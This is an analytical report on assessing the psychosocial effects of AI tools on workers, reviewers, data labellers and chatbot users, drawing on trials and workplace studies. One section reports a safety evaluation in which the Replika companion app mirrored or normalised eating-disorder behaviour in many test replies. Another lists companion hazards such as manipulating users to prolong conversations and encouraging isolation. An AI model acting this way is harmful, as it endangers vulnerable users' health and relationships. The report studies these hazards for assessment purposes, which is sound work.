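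Current practice suggests that many firms would overlook workload when assessing AI. In December 2025, FRA published a study based on interviews with developers, users and experts in five EU countries, covering AI in employment, education, asylum, policing and public benefits. Many of the organisations were familiar with data protection and bias but had no systematic way to assess other rights, and they often relied on human oversight to manage risks. An interview study cannot show how common this is across Europe, but the findings fit the experience of the support centre, where a privacy officer and a bias tester would both have had plenty to examine without asking about the gap between calls.

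### An assessment of job quality

The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, has tried to close this gap with its Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment, published in 2023 with funding from the UK's data protection regulator. Employers identify the people a system could affect, work with them to assess its effects in advance, act on the findings and keep evaluating. They judge the system against ten features of good work: access to work, fair pay, fair conditions, equality, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing, support, participation and learning.

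At the support centre, the question about autonomy would have led the company to consider automatic call assignment before the launch. The question about learning would have led it to consider the veterans' unused skills, and the question about fair pay would have led it to ask whether agents get anything in return for taking 60 calls instead of 50. That last question is close to Siegrist's effort-reward model, and the six points in Article 27 would not prompt it.

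The approach suits workers better than the other two assessments do, but it is voluntary. Like the New South Wales scorecard, it relies on people's judgment before anyone has worked with the tool, and there seems to be no published test of whether jobs turn out better at employers that use it. Its main strength may be that workers help define the harm, since the support centre's agents were the first to notice where its angry callers were going.

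### Data labellers and content moderators

Suppose that, to train its routing software to detect angry callers, the vendor paid 40 people to listen to recorded calls and label each one as calm, annoyed or abusive. These workers would hear far more abuse in a day than any agent, and they couldn't calm the caller down or hang up.

These labellers would not appear in the centre's rights assessment, because Article 27 covers people whom the system's use is likely to affect, and the harm to labellers comes from building it. ISO's guidance also covers development and has a category for other interested parties. A vendor could list its labellers there, but the standard's main headings don't explicitly mention them, so an assessor could leave them out.

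The omission matters because labelling can seriously harm the people who do it. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The four workers it interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. This is a small group, but a psychosocial assessment would have identified disturbing material, low pay and little control as hazards before the work began.

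Content moderators are in a slightly better position. If software assigns their work according to their past behaviour or scores their speed, the system is high-risk and an EU employer will have to inform them about it. But a filter that decides which posts need human review is not an employment system, even though it can greatly increase moderators' exposure to disturbing posts. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts a day, of which 50 (5%) are disturbing. If the company introduces a filter that clears most of the harmless posts, and 20% of those left are disturbing, a moderator with the same quota will see 200 disturbing posts a day.

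An assessment of the filter might record fewer errors and faster removal of illegal posts. In the EU, the moderator's employer would still have to assess the extra exposure under general safety law, and could cut the quota or rotate people onto other work. Protection for labellers in other countries depends on local law and what the buyer demands. When the support centre asks its vendor where the training data came from, it could also ask who labelled the calls, how many hours a day they listened and whether they could skip calls.

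## AI assistants and agents in office and software work

Office workers mostly give instructions to AI tools rather than take instructions from them. An assistant drafts an email or summarises a meeting when someone asks. An agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as writing and testing software, and a worker then checks the result. Most of the new rules on algorithmic management do not cover tools that neither assign nor evaluate work, but the employer's general duty to assess health risks still applies. Research from 2026 suggests that AI tools relieve people of some tedious work but also give them more to do and more to check.

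### More work at two technology companies

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed people at work two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Staff took on more work anyway. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers spent time correcting it and coaching the colleagues who wrote it. People sent prompts over lunch or just before leaving their desks, and some later realised that their breaks no longer felt like breaks. Staff also kept several tasks running at once and had to check them often.

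Many of them enjoyed it, at least at first, which makes this kind of overload easy to miss. An assessor who asked whether targets were reasonable would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had set any. The study has no comparison company and the article gives no figures for hours worked, so the study is better evidence of how the extra work arises than of how much there is.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software firm whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull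 requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

They estimated AI's share of the increase with difference-in-differences. The comparison group was colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once, so AI may or may not explain it.

Working time rose much less than output. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Even these increases may be overstated, since every additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

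Most of the cost fell on the people who check the code.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of developers reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure counts every pull request, including those that only software reviewed. The number that people actually looked at rose by less, roughly:

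3.1 × (0.68 ÷ 0.89) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.6 times per reviewer

But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would once have needed seven hours a month to check 40 changes of 35 lines, and would now need about 19.5 hours to check 64 changes of 61 lines. Reviewers do not seem to have spent that extra time. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, it now produces 310, and the number that get no human review has risen from 11 to 99.

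The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Slower damage could still appear, as He and colleagues point out, but so far the company may not have needed all its earlier checking. If so, it could openly exempt low-risk changes from human review, which would be better for reviewers than leaving them to approve changes without reading them.

The company's records show what workers were exposed to but not how they felt. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads and concludes that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. The developers also said that AI review tools helped them understand changes and decide which ones deserved attention. Most of the roughly 240 code reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests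 and saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as part of the pressure.

### Fatigue and relief

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp et al., 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People felt more productive with up to three tools and less productive with four or more.

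According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue. Among workers who had, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those who had not.

The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that the tools caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may use the tools more. The 14% figure is weaker still, because respondents were asked whether they had ever felt this way, in a question that named AI as the cause. BCG also sells advice on introducing AI. But the link between oversight and fatigue fits what the code reviewers described.

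The survey also found that workers who used AI to cut the time they spent on repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who did not, and felt more connected to their colleagues. BCG's summary of the article suggests that this is because AI leaves time for more creative and positive activities. An employer should therefore ask which tasks the tool removed and which it added. For example, an accounts clerk may no longer type in invoices but now check 300 automatic entries a day.

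The effect on motivation seems to depend on whether people cared about the task. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compared 201 people's ratings of creative work done with and without AI. Their average intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) was 4.93 without AI and 4.08 with it. If individual differences follow a bell curve, about 69% of people were less intrinsically motivated with AI. Motivation by outside rewards fell less than half as much. The researchers suggest that AI reduces people's sense of driving the process more than it affects the finished product.

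*Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writers, finds that several ways of working with AI save time, but a passive role in the early creative stage can reduce both satisfaction and quality. Stronger writers may lose the most, as experienced staff at the support centre lost more than newcomers. These findings don't imply that people would be less satisfied if AI took over routine tasks such as expense claims.

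### Where the existing categories work

ISO 45003's hazard groups cover most of these findings, including those on role clarity, where the same change can both help and harm. In *Dual pathways of generative AI use*, a survey of 541 employees at Chinese high-technology firms, people who used generative AI more were less sure of their role but more confident about taking on wider tasks.

| Category | Evidence of harm | Evidence of benefit |
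|---|---|---|
| Workload | More code to review; prompts during breaks; tiring oversight | Less repetitive work, with lower burnout |
| Control | Less satisfaction when people only edit what AI has begun | People can start tasks that once depended on a colleague |
| Role clarity | Designers write code and engineers repair it; roles become vaguer | More confidence in taking on wider tasks |
| Job security | Some employers dismiss people who do not use AI | None in these studies |
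| Support | People turn to the tool instead of a colleague | Fatigue is lower where managers offer training and help |

There is little evidence for the job security entry. He et al. mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. An employer that judges people by how much they use AI also has to monitor that use, which raises the same problems as Amazon's scanners.

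There is also little research on how to organise the work. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on workplace technology and found that 87 dealt with psychosocial outcomes, 14 with who has the authority to decide, and only four with how to divide tasks between people and AI. Employers can change the last two directly, so the lack of research on them is a practical problem.

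### Four hazards that fit poorly

**Fading skills.** Workers can notice and report unused skills, which are on ISO's list, but a skill can also fade while the worker is content. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI did worse once the researchers took it away. The paper argues that easy answers also remove the experience of mastering something difficult, which is a major source of motivation. It accepts that a reliable tool can make up for reduced effort on well-structured tasks. The loss therefore matters most when the tool fails or is withdrawn. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied dropped one of its two main coding tools in February 2026.

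Skill is also part of how people see themselves. Schiffer, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), in *Look*, discuss twelve workplace AI projects, mostly in manufacturing, including one in which AI would take over choosing machine settings from a specialist. They point out that the specialist might feel less competent, or might feel valued for teaching the system. An employer could test staff on a typical task without AI twice a year and keep the results from their managers.

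**Responsibility for AI-written work.** A reviewer who approves AI-written code may be blamed if it fails, although neither the reviewer nor the colleague who submitted it wrote it. Questionnaires ask whether people know what their employer expects of them, but a reviewer may know exactly and still be unable to do it, like the supervisor with 2.25 seconds to check each call assignment. A company could name one person who must understand each important change, and state in writing that nobody will blame reviewers for the categories of change it has decided to let through unread.

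**Review speed.** Having to check work faster than anyone can looks like ordinary overload, but a workload survey may not detect it, because someone who approves changes without reading them can truthfully answer that they finish their work on time. Review logs are more useful. At 200 lines an hour, a 61-line change takes about 18 minutes to review, so a team whose median approval comes two minutes after opening the change is not reading much of the code. As at the support centre, the safety officer should see only team figures.

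**Less contact with colleagues.** Existing questions about support ask whether help is available and how people treat each other, so the answers don't get worse when a worker asks the assistant instead of a colleague. Ranganathan and Ye found that AI reduced people's dependence on others, and they recommend protecting time for conversation, but the BCG survey found more connection among people who had handed repetitive tasks to AI. An employer could ask workers how many times in the past week they discussed their work with a colleague, and compare the answers with those from before the launch.

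### A list of 8,356 generated risks

Another way to find missing hazards is to have an AI model write a list. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, did this for workplace agents in six steps:

1. They drew up a framework of where risks arise: in the agent, its goals and its surroundings; in how people deal with it; and in wider effects on organisations and society. Three experts commented on it.
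2. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 jobs from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations.
3. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write up to five risk scenarios for each task. This produced 8,356, each with a severity label and a note on whether the agent was helping the worker or doing the whole task.
4. They had 45 workers from ten jobs rate a sample, and a Google model rate everything.
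5. They added 233 real cases, of which 222 were workplace incidents from public databases and 11 were failures in a test of live agents. They then sorted the scenarios by extending an existing list of generative AI risks.
6. They checked the categories for overlap, compared them with ten other lists, and had 26 workers use them.

The result has 15 categories. The percentages are shares of the generated scenarios.

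| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| What the agent does | Erroneous actions (30.6%), defective outputs (8.0%), discriminatory outcomes (4.2%), manipulative behaviour (0.1%) |
| Workers | Capability erosion (21.3%), physical risks (5.6%), psychological and social risks (4.1%), employment displacement (1.0%) |
| The organisation | Operational failures (8.9%), reputational risks (6.2%), financial losses (5.8%), strategic failures (3.5%) |
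| Society | Societal functioning (0.4%), environment and ecosystems (0.4%), geopolitical and security risks (0%) |

These shares depend on the tasks, the prompt and the model, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the risks occur. The last category is included only because it appeared in the real incidents, as the model never produced an example of it.

The list covers fading skills (capability erosion) and careless checking well. In 1,420 scenarios, 17% of the total, workers stop questioning what the agent produces. Nearly all the capability erosion scenarios (97%) involve an agent that helps a worker, which companies often consider the safer arrangement. But a safety officer would have to fit most of a normal hazard list under "psychological and social risks", one category out of 15.

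The validation is weaker than it looks. Workers gave the scenarios an average plausibility rating of 4.03 out of 5, across 450 ratings. But workers in the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the ratings cover only 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the total. The Google model's average rating was 4.81. La Malfa and colleagues had a second model rate 370 of the scenarios again, and the two models gave the same broad verdict on plausibility 98.9% of the time. But two models that each called 98% of scenarios plausible at random would agree about 96% of the time.

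In the usability test, the 26 workers sorted 130 risks with both the new list and the older one it extends. They found the new list slightly easier to use, rating it 5.75 on a seven-point scale against 5.46 for the older one. The headline figure, that they preferred the new list 64% of the time, excludes 46 ties. With ties included, they rated it easier in 54 of the 130 cases, or 42%.

### Generated lists and workers' own accounts

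An employer can get a generated list of hazards with little effort before anyone has used the tool. The list also includes hazards that workers are badly placed to report, such as the loss of a skill they no longer practise, and nobody has to risk annoying a manager by mentioning them.

The list's weakness is that it describes a typical job. The model in this study received a task description and the framework, with no information about staffing, targets or seating. It could have produced the general risk that a call-routing tool might treat agents unfairly, but not the specific facts that one centre's tool sends angry callers to veteran agents or that couriers wait four minutes at a restaurant counter. Having workers rate the list does not replace consultation, because they are not asked what it leaves out.

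Consulting workers can also miss gradual harms. The staff Ranganathan and Ye observed often took on extra work gladly, and some noticed only in hindsight that their breaks had stopped helping. Schiffer and colleagues recommend involving workers from the start of development, which helps build trust, but workers may still not foresee such harms.

If an employer uses both staff interviews and generated scenarios, the safety officer should first ask staff open questions about an ordinary day, because people who see a list first tend to talk about what is on it. The officer can then show them one or two generated scenarios per category and ask which have happened, which could happen and which are nonsense. A job in the study had about 70 scenarios, far too many for an interview. The employer should also record which hazards came only from staff and which only from the model. After assessing a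 few tools, the employer would know whether the generated list was worth the time.

### When the tool changes every few weeks

AI tools can change between inspections, unlike the machines safety officers are used to. In the ten months after its target, the company that He and colleagues studied had three major model releases, replaced one coding tool with another and began to approve some changes automatically. Its logs did not record which model each developer was using, so the researchers could not tell when anyone switched. They also could not say much about the effect of each release, because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last one.

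Updates make survey results harder to interpret, as at the support centre. They also make training out of date, since a lesson on where the assistant makes mistakes may be wrong after the next release. Even improvements can create hazards. La Malfa and colleagues cite older research on automation which found that the more reliable a system is, the less people practise the skills they need when it fails. If an assistant's error rate falls from one answer in ten to one in 200, staff will have fewer errors to correct and more reason to stop checking.

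Repeating the whole assessment after every update would not work. A tool that changes every three weeks has about 17 versions a year, and few people would answer 17 questionnaires. The version number is also a poor guide, because a minor release can let an agent send emails without asking while a major one may alter nothing that staff notice. The review should depend on changes in the work. An employer could reassess the affected jobs within four weeks whenever one of these happens:

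- The tool can do something new without asking first, such as sending, approving or deleting.
- Staff have to check a new kind of output, or stop checking an old one.
- Managers change a target, a deadline or the number of staff because of the tool.
- The amount of output per person checking it rises by more than 20% since the last review.

The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but it would give an early warning. If reviewers' load doubles at a steady rate over ten months, it passes 20% in under three months, whereas an annual survey might not take place until after it had doubled. Small changes can add up without triggering anything, so the employer should also look at the pooled logs and talk to a few staff every quarter. Espinal Maya's example of a well-run firm also reviews the division of tasks between people and AI quarterly. With these checks, a full questionnaire once a year is enough.

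Where possible, half the teams should get a major new version a month before the rest so the two groups can be compared, since soon no teams will be without AI. A small firm cannot negotiate this with the supplier of its office software, and may not hear about an update until after it happens. It can still record the date when staff first notice a difference and, where the settings allow, leave new features off until someone has consulted the people who will have to check the results.

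## Chatbots and AI companions outside work

An employer that introduces an AI assistant has to consider how it affects staff, but the company that makes the assistant usually has no such duty towards people who use it at home. Two trials from 2026 suggest that an assessment of home use would find effects on loneliness. In one, a daily personal conversation with AI made French adults lonelier on average. In the other, giving up AI for two weeks made American ChatGPT users slightly less lonely. Workplace methods can measure effects like these, but they rely on an employer to act on the results.

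### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran one of the first large trials of chatbot use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss whatever they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology), making nine groups. The results describe only the most diligent 39% of participants, the 981 of 2,539 who finished and kept to the rules.

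The researchers measured four outcomes every week. The table's last column shows the difference in final score for each standard deviation of extra daily use, adjusted for the starting score.

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Scale | Average at the start | Difference with more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated or left out | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
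| Emotional dependence | Distress without the chatbot; a sense of needing it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | Compulsive use that disrupts daily life | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

The starting figures for dependence and problematic use come from the end of the first week, because participants had to use the chatbot before they could depend on it. All four differences are statistically significant but small. The difference in loneliness is about 4% of the standard deviation of loneliness at the start.

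The trial doesn't show that longer use caused any of these differences, because the researchers set a minimum of five minutes and let people decide how much longer to talk. For example, a participant whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier, see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT for longer, all because of the break-up. Adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not account for the break-up, which came later.

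The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Across all nine groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

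The comparisons between groups should have been the most reliable results, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Their first analysis found that people who used a voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But it adjusted for daily use, which depended partly on the group. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and people with the expressive voice 6.16. At six minutes a day, the analysis was therefore comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary users of the expressive voice, which undoes some of the randomisation. The abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

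Longer studies without random assignment also leave cause and effect unclear. In one, described by 404 Media, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and loneliness predicted later chatbot use about as strongly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) linked sustained companion use to lower well-being through less contact with other people. This could mean that companions replace human company, or that people whose social lives are shrinking turn to companions.

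### Trials that changed how much people used AI

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned half of a sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, and the other half to carry on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the second, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family, although they rated the conversations as pleasant. Fréget suggested that such conversations may prolong rumination and leave people slightly less inclined to go out.

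The trial was designed to be able to detect harm that few individuals would notice. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), set a target of about 8,000 people in the final survey, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The control group could keep using AI, so the trial measures the effect of extra personal conversations, not of having a chatbot at all. Participants also knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have influenced their answers, as at the support centre.

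Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away instead in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

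Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03). That would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change detectably.

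Surprisingly, about 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When the 14-day group described how their social lives had changed, 8% of the answers mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Researchers who study AI assistants in offices worry about a similar loss of contact with colleagues. How much people benefited from stopping did not depend on their daily minutes of use, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more, which is another reason not to treat minutes per day as the measure of exposure.

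The trial has weaknesses, some of which could flatter the result:

- Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join, which probably excluded those who valued it most.
- The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. A bigger bonus might cheer people up, although their mood did not improve.
- In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the other group.
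- The researchers planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than that, but results that only just reach statistical significance tend to overstate the true effect.

Smaller trials have found no harm. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to Replika, a companion app, or played word games every day for 21 days. A summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who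 chatted with a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

These results are compatible with the larger trials. With two equal groups, the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(4 ÷ number of people)

By this calculation, the smallest effect that a trial of 183 people could reliably detect is about 0.41 standard deviations, four times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found. For a trial of 8,000, it is 0.06. Measuring people before and after lowers these thresholds somewhat, but a trial of 183 people would still probably miss an effect of 0.10, whether good or bad.

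### How developers test for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests, and its 2026 system cards, the safety reports for new models, include the results. The score is the share of test conversations in which the model's reply follows company policy, for example by not encouraging someone to rely on the chatbot instead of other people. In some newer tests another model plays the user, so the conversation can develop over many turns instead of following a fixed script.

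Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, show in detail how researchers can build such a test, in this case for Replika:

1. They wrote nine characters, including people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible descriptions.
2. They had a Google model play each character and fill in standard clinical questionnaires, to check that the answers matched the condition.
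3. Each character spent 40 exchanges getting to know Replika, because companion apps can behave differently once they have a history with someone.
4. The characters then went through 25 risky scenarios, such as hiding an eating disorder, for up to 15 turns each. Another program checked that every message stayed in character.
5. A language model labelled the replies as harmful or not.

Of 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and the share reached 62.5% in scenarios where characters with eating disorders tried to make up for having eaten. Replika tended to mirror or normalise what the characters told it. The team chose the scenarios for their danger, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary users receive harmful replies. Most companion apps do not let outsiders connect a program directly, so the team had to automate a web browser, but an app's own developer could run the same test far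 more easily.

These tests suit hazards that appear in a single conversation, such as encouragement to skip meals. They cannot detect gradual changes in someone's life, because a simulated user has no friendships or sleep to lose. Fifteen turns are also very few compared with a year of evening use. Similarly, measuring a metal press's noise in the manufacturer's laboratory is useful but doesn't show how many hours the operator will stand beside it.

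Good replies may not prevent this kind of harm either. In the four-week trial, 47% of messages from the text version of ChatGPT showed empathy, compared with 29% from the neutral voice version. The text version also reminded people more often of the value of human connection. Yet the revised analysis found no significant difference in outcomes between the groups. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning their mother, the reply will pass every test of emotional reliance, whether or not this harms their relationship.

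Counting signs of attachment in real conversations, as OpenAI did, comes closer to measuring exposure. But it misses users who have stopped seeing friends and never mention it.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied a hazard that companies create when they change or end a product that people are using for companionship. They collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 and sorted them into six types. The cases involved 19 platforms, including ChatGPT, Replika and Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters.

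| Type of disruption | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion disappears | 11 | Soulmate, a companion app, shut down |
| The underlying model changes | 4 | Character.AI's new model made characters repetitive and inconsistent |
| A feature disappears | 1 | Replika removed erotic role-play |
| Less interaction or history is available | 7 | Chai, a chat app, cut visible history to 14 days |
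| Some kinds of conversation are no longer possible | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic role-play for teenagers |
| One way of reaching the companion closes | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store |

Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 of the 30 cases, commercial or organisational trouble in 11 and technical development in five (one case had two reasons). Safety law ranks removing a hazard above all other measures. Removing a noisy press does not cause grief, but when Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for users under 18, it removed one hazard and created another, because some of those users were very attached to their characters.

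Do and colleagues then rated each case as high or low on four dimensions of risk, using only facts available before the change or as it took effect. Companies can therefore use the same method to rate a planned change. Each dimension has a close counterpart in a workplace reorganisation.

| Dimension | Question about the companion | Cases rated high | Counterpart at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Does the change remove something that sustains the relationship? | 22 | Which tasks, colleagues or powers will the worker lose? |
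| Population vulnerability | Does it directly affect children or people with health problems? | 9 | Does it affect young workers, or staff who are already unwell? |
| Communication deficit | Did users lack clear information in advance? | 20 | Did the employer inform and consult staff in time? |
| Transition-support deficit | Was there no practical help, such as a way to export conversations? | 22 | Is there retraining, another post or time to adjust? |

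Two researchers rated the cases separately, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.73 and 0.83, which is good for judgments of this kind. Nobody has published this check for the New South Wales scorecard.

To estimate the effects, the researchers took the 19 cases with a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software classified each post as expressing anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, or not. A word list measured the tone and emotional intensity of grief. The statistical method, an interrupted time series, projects the earlier pattern forward and looks for a break on the day of the change:

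expected level on a given day = usual level + earlier trend + movement in comparison forums + jump on the day of the change + change in trend afterwards

The comparison forums covered films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Like the support centre's two offices without the tool, they reflect events that affect everyone. The model estimated all 19 cases together, which let the effect differ between cases and also gave an average.

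On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5% (95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise). The stress gradually faded over the following two weeks. Where a change removed something that sustained the relationship, the odds of a post expressing suicidal thoughts rose 46% more than in other cases (interval 10% to 91%), and the odds of loneliness rose 35% more. Without practical help for the transition, the odds of loneliness rose 49% more (7% to 108%). Neither poor communication nor having vulnerable users made much immediate difference, but with only 19 cases the study could easily have missed an effect.

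These are changes in what people write, which may not match changes in how individuals feel. An upsetting change brings upset people to a forum, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody feels worse than before. The classifiers also make many mistakes with rare messages. Their reported accuracy was about 90%. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 posts truly express suicidal thoughts and that the software is right 90% of the time for both kinds of post:

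correctly flagged = 20 × 0.9 = 18

wrongly flagged = 980 × 0.1 = 98

The software would flag 116 posts, most of them wrongly. An 11.5% rise in the odds of a flag would bring the total to about 128. The 12 extra flags could reflect real despair, or only many forum users writing that their companion has "died".

The choice of cases adds to the uncertainty. Except where users lost the companion completely, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was evidence that users reacted badly to it. This left out changes that users accepted quietly, which makes the average effect look larger.

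The framework is still a good checklist, with one gap. It covers whether the company told users about the change, but not whether it consulted them, as an employer would have to. When Chai shortened the chat history that users could see, users explained that they went back to old conversations and resumed them.

### What carries over from the workplace

Listing hazards works well for chatbots too, though nobody has yet written a list for them as broad as ISO 45003's. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) lists five hazards: excessive attachment, crossed boundaries, abusive role-play, manipulation to prolong a conversation, and encouragement of isolation. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses 18 traits, such as the lack of a natural end to the relationship and the company's ability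 to withdraw the product, and presents their links to harm as hypotheses for others to test. Both lists concern companions, so an assessor using them would overlook people who become lonelier because a useful assistant has replaced small favours from friends.

**Measured exposure** is easier to get outside work than at work. A chatbot company can see how long, how often and how late at night people talk to its product, without having to ask them. But it sees only the use of its own product, and the more of the content it reads, the more it intrudes on very private conversations. An outside body could hold the records and report only group averages, as the support centre's occupational health service did.

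**Before-and-after surveys** carry over too, and a chatbot company could do them better than almost any employer. The support centre struggled because it had only four offices, but a company with an app can assign a new feature to users at random and send both groups the same short loneliness questionnaire a month later. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, which together make up 2.5% of the users of an app with 500,000. Companies already run experiments on their users, as Chai did with its chat history, so they would mainly need to add a question about how people are doing. They would also have to survey people who had stopped using the app, since users it harmed or disappointed may leave first.

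Knox and colleagues' definition of harm helps in designing these experiments. It compares a person's situation with what it would be without the companion, and with what it would be with a more responsibly designed one. A company can test the second comparison by randomising features. The first needs a group that goes without the companion, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and a company has little commercial reason to run such a trial.

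**Assessing a change before making it** carries over most directly. A company that plans to retire a model can assess the retirement on the four dimensions and consider leaving the old version available for a while. Keeping it for an extra month for a randomly chosen half of users would also provide a comparison group. Employers can do something similar before a major update to an office assistant.

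The remaining parts of the workplace method depend on things that users do not have.

A duty holder who controls the conditions is the most important of these. When the support centre's survey showed a loss of influence, the company could change the software, the targets and the staffing. A chatbot company can change its product, including reminders, memory and how the chatbot responds when someone wants to stop, but it cannot give a user friends or more sleep. If it limits sessions to an hour, the user can open a competitor's app. It is reasonable to hold a company responsible for its design choices and for measuring their effects, but not for its users' loneliness as a whole.

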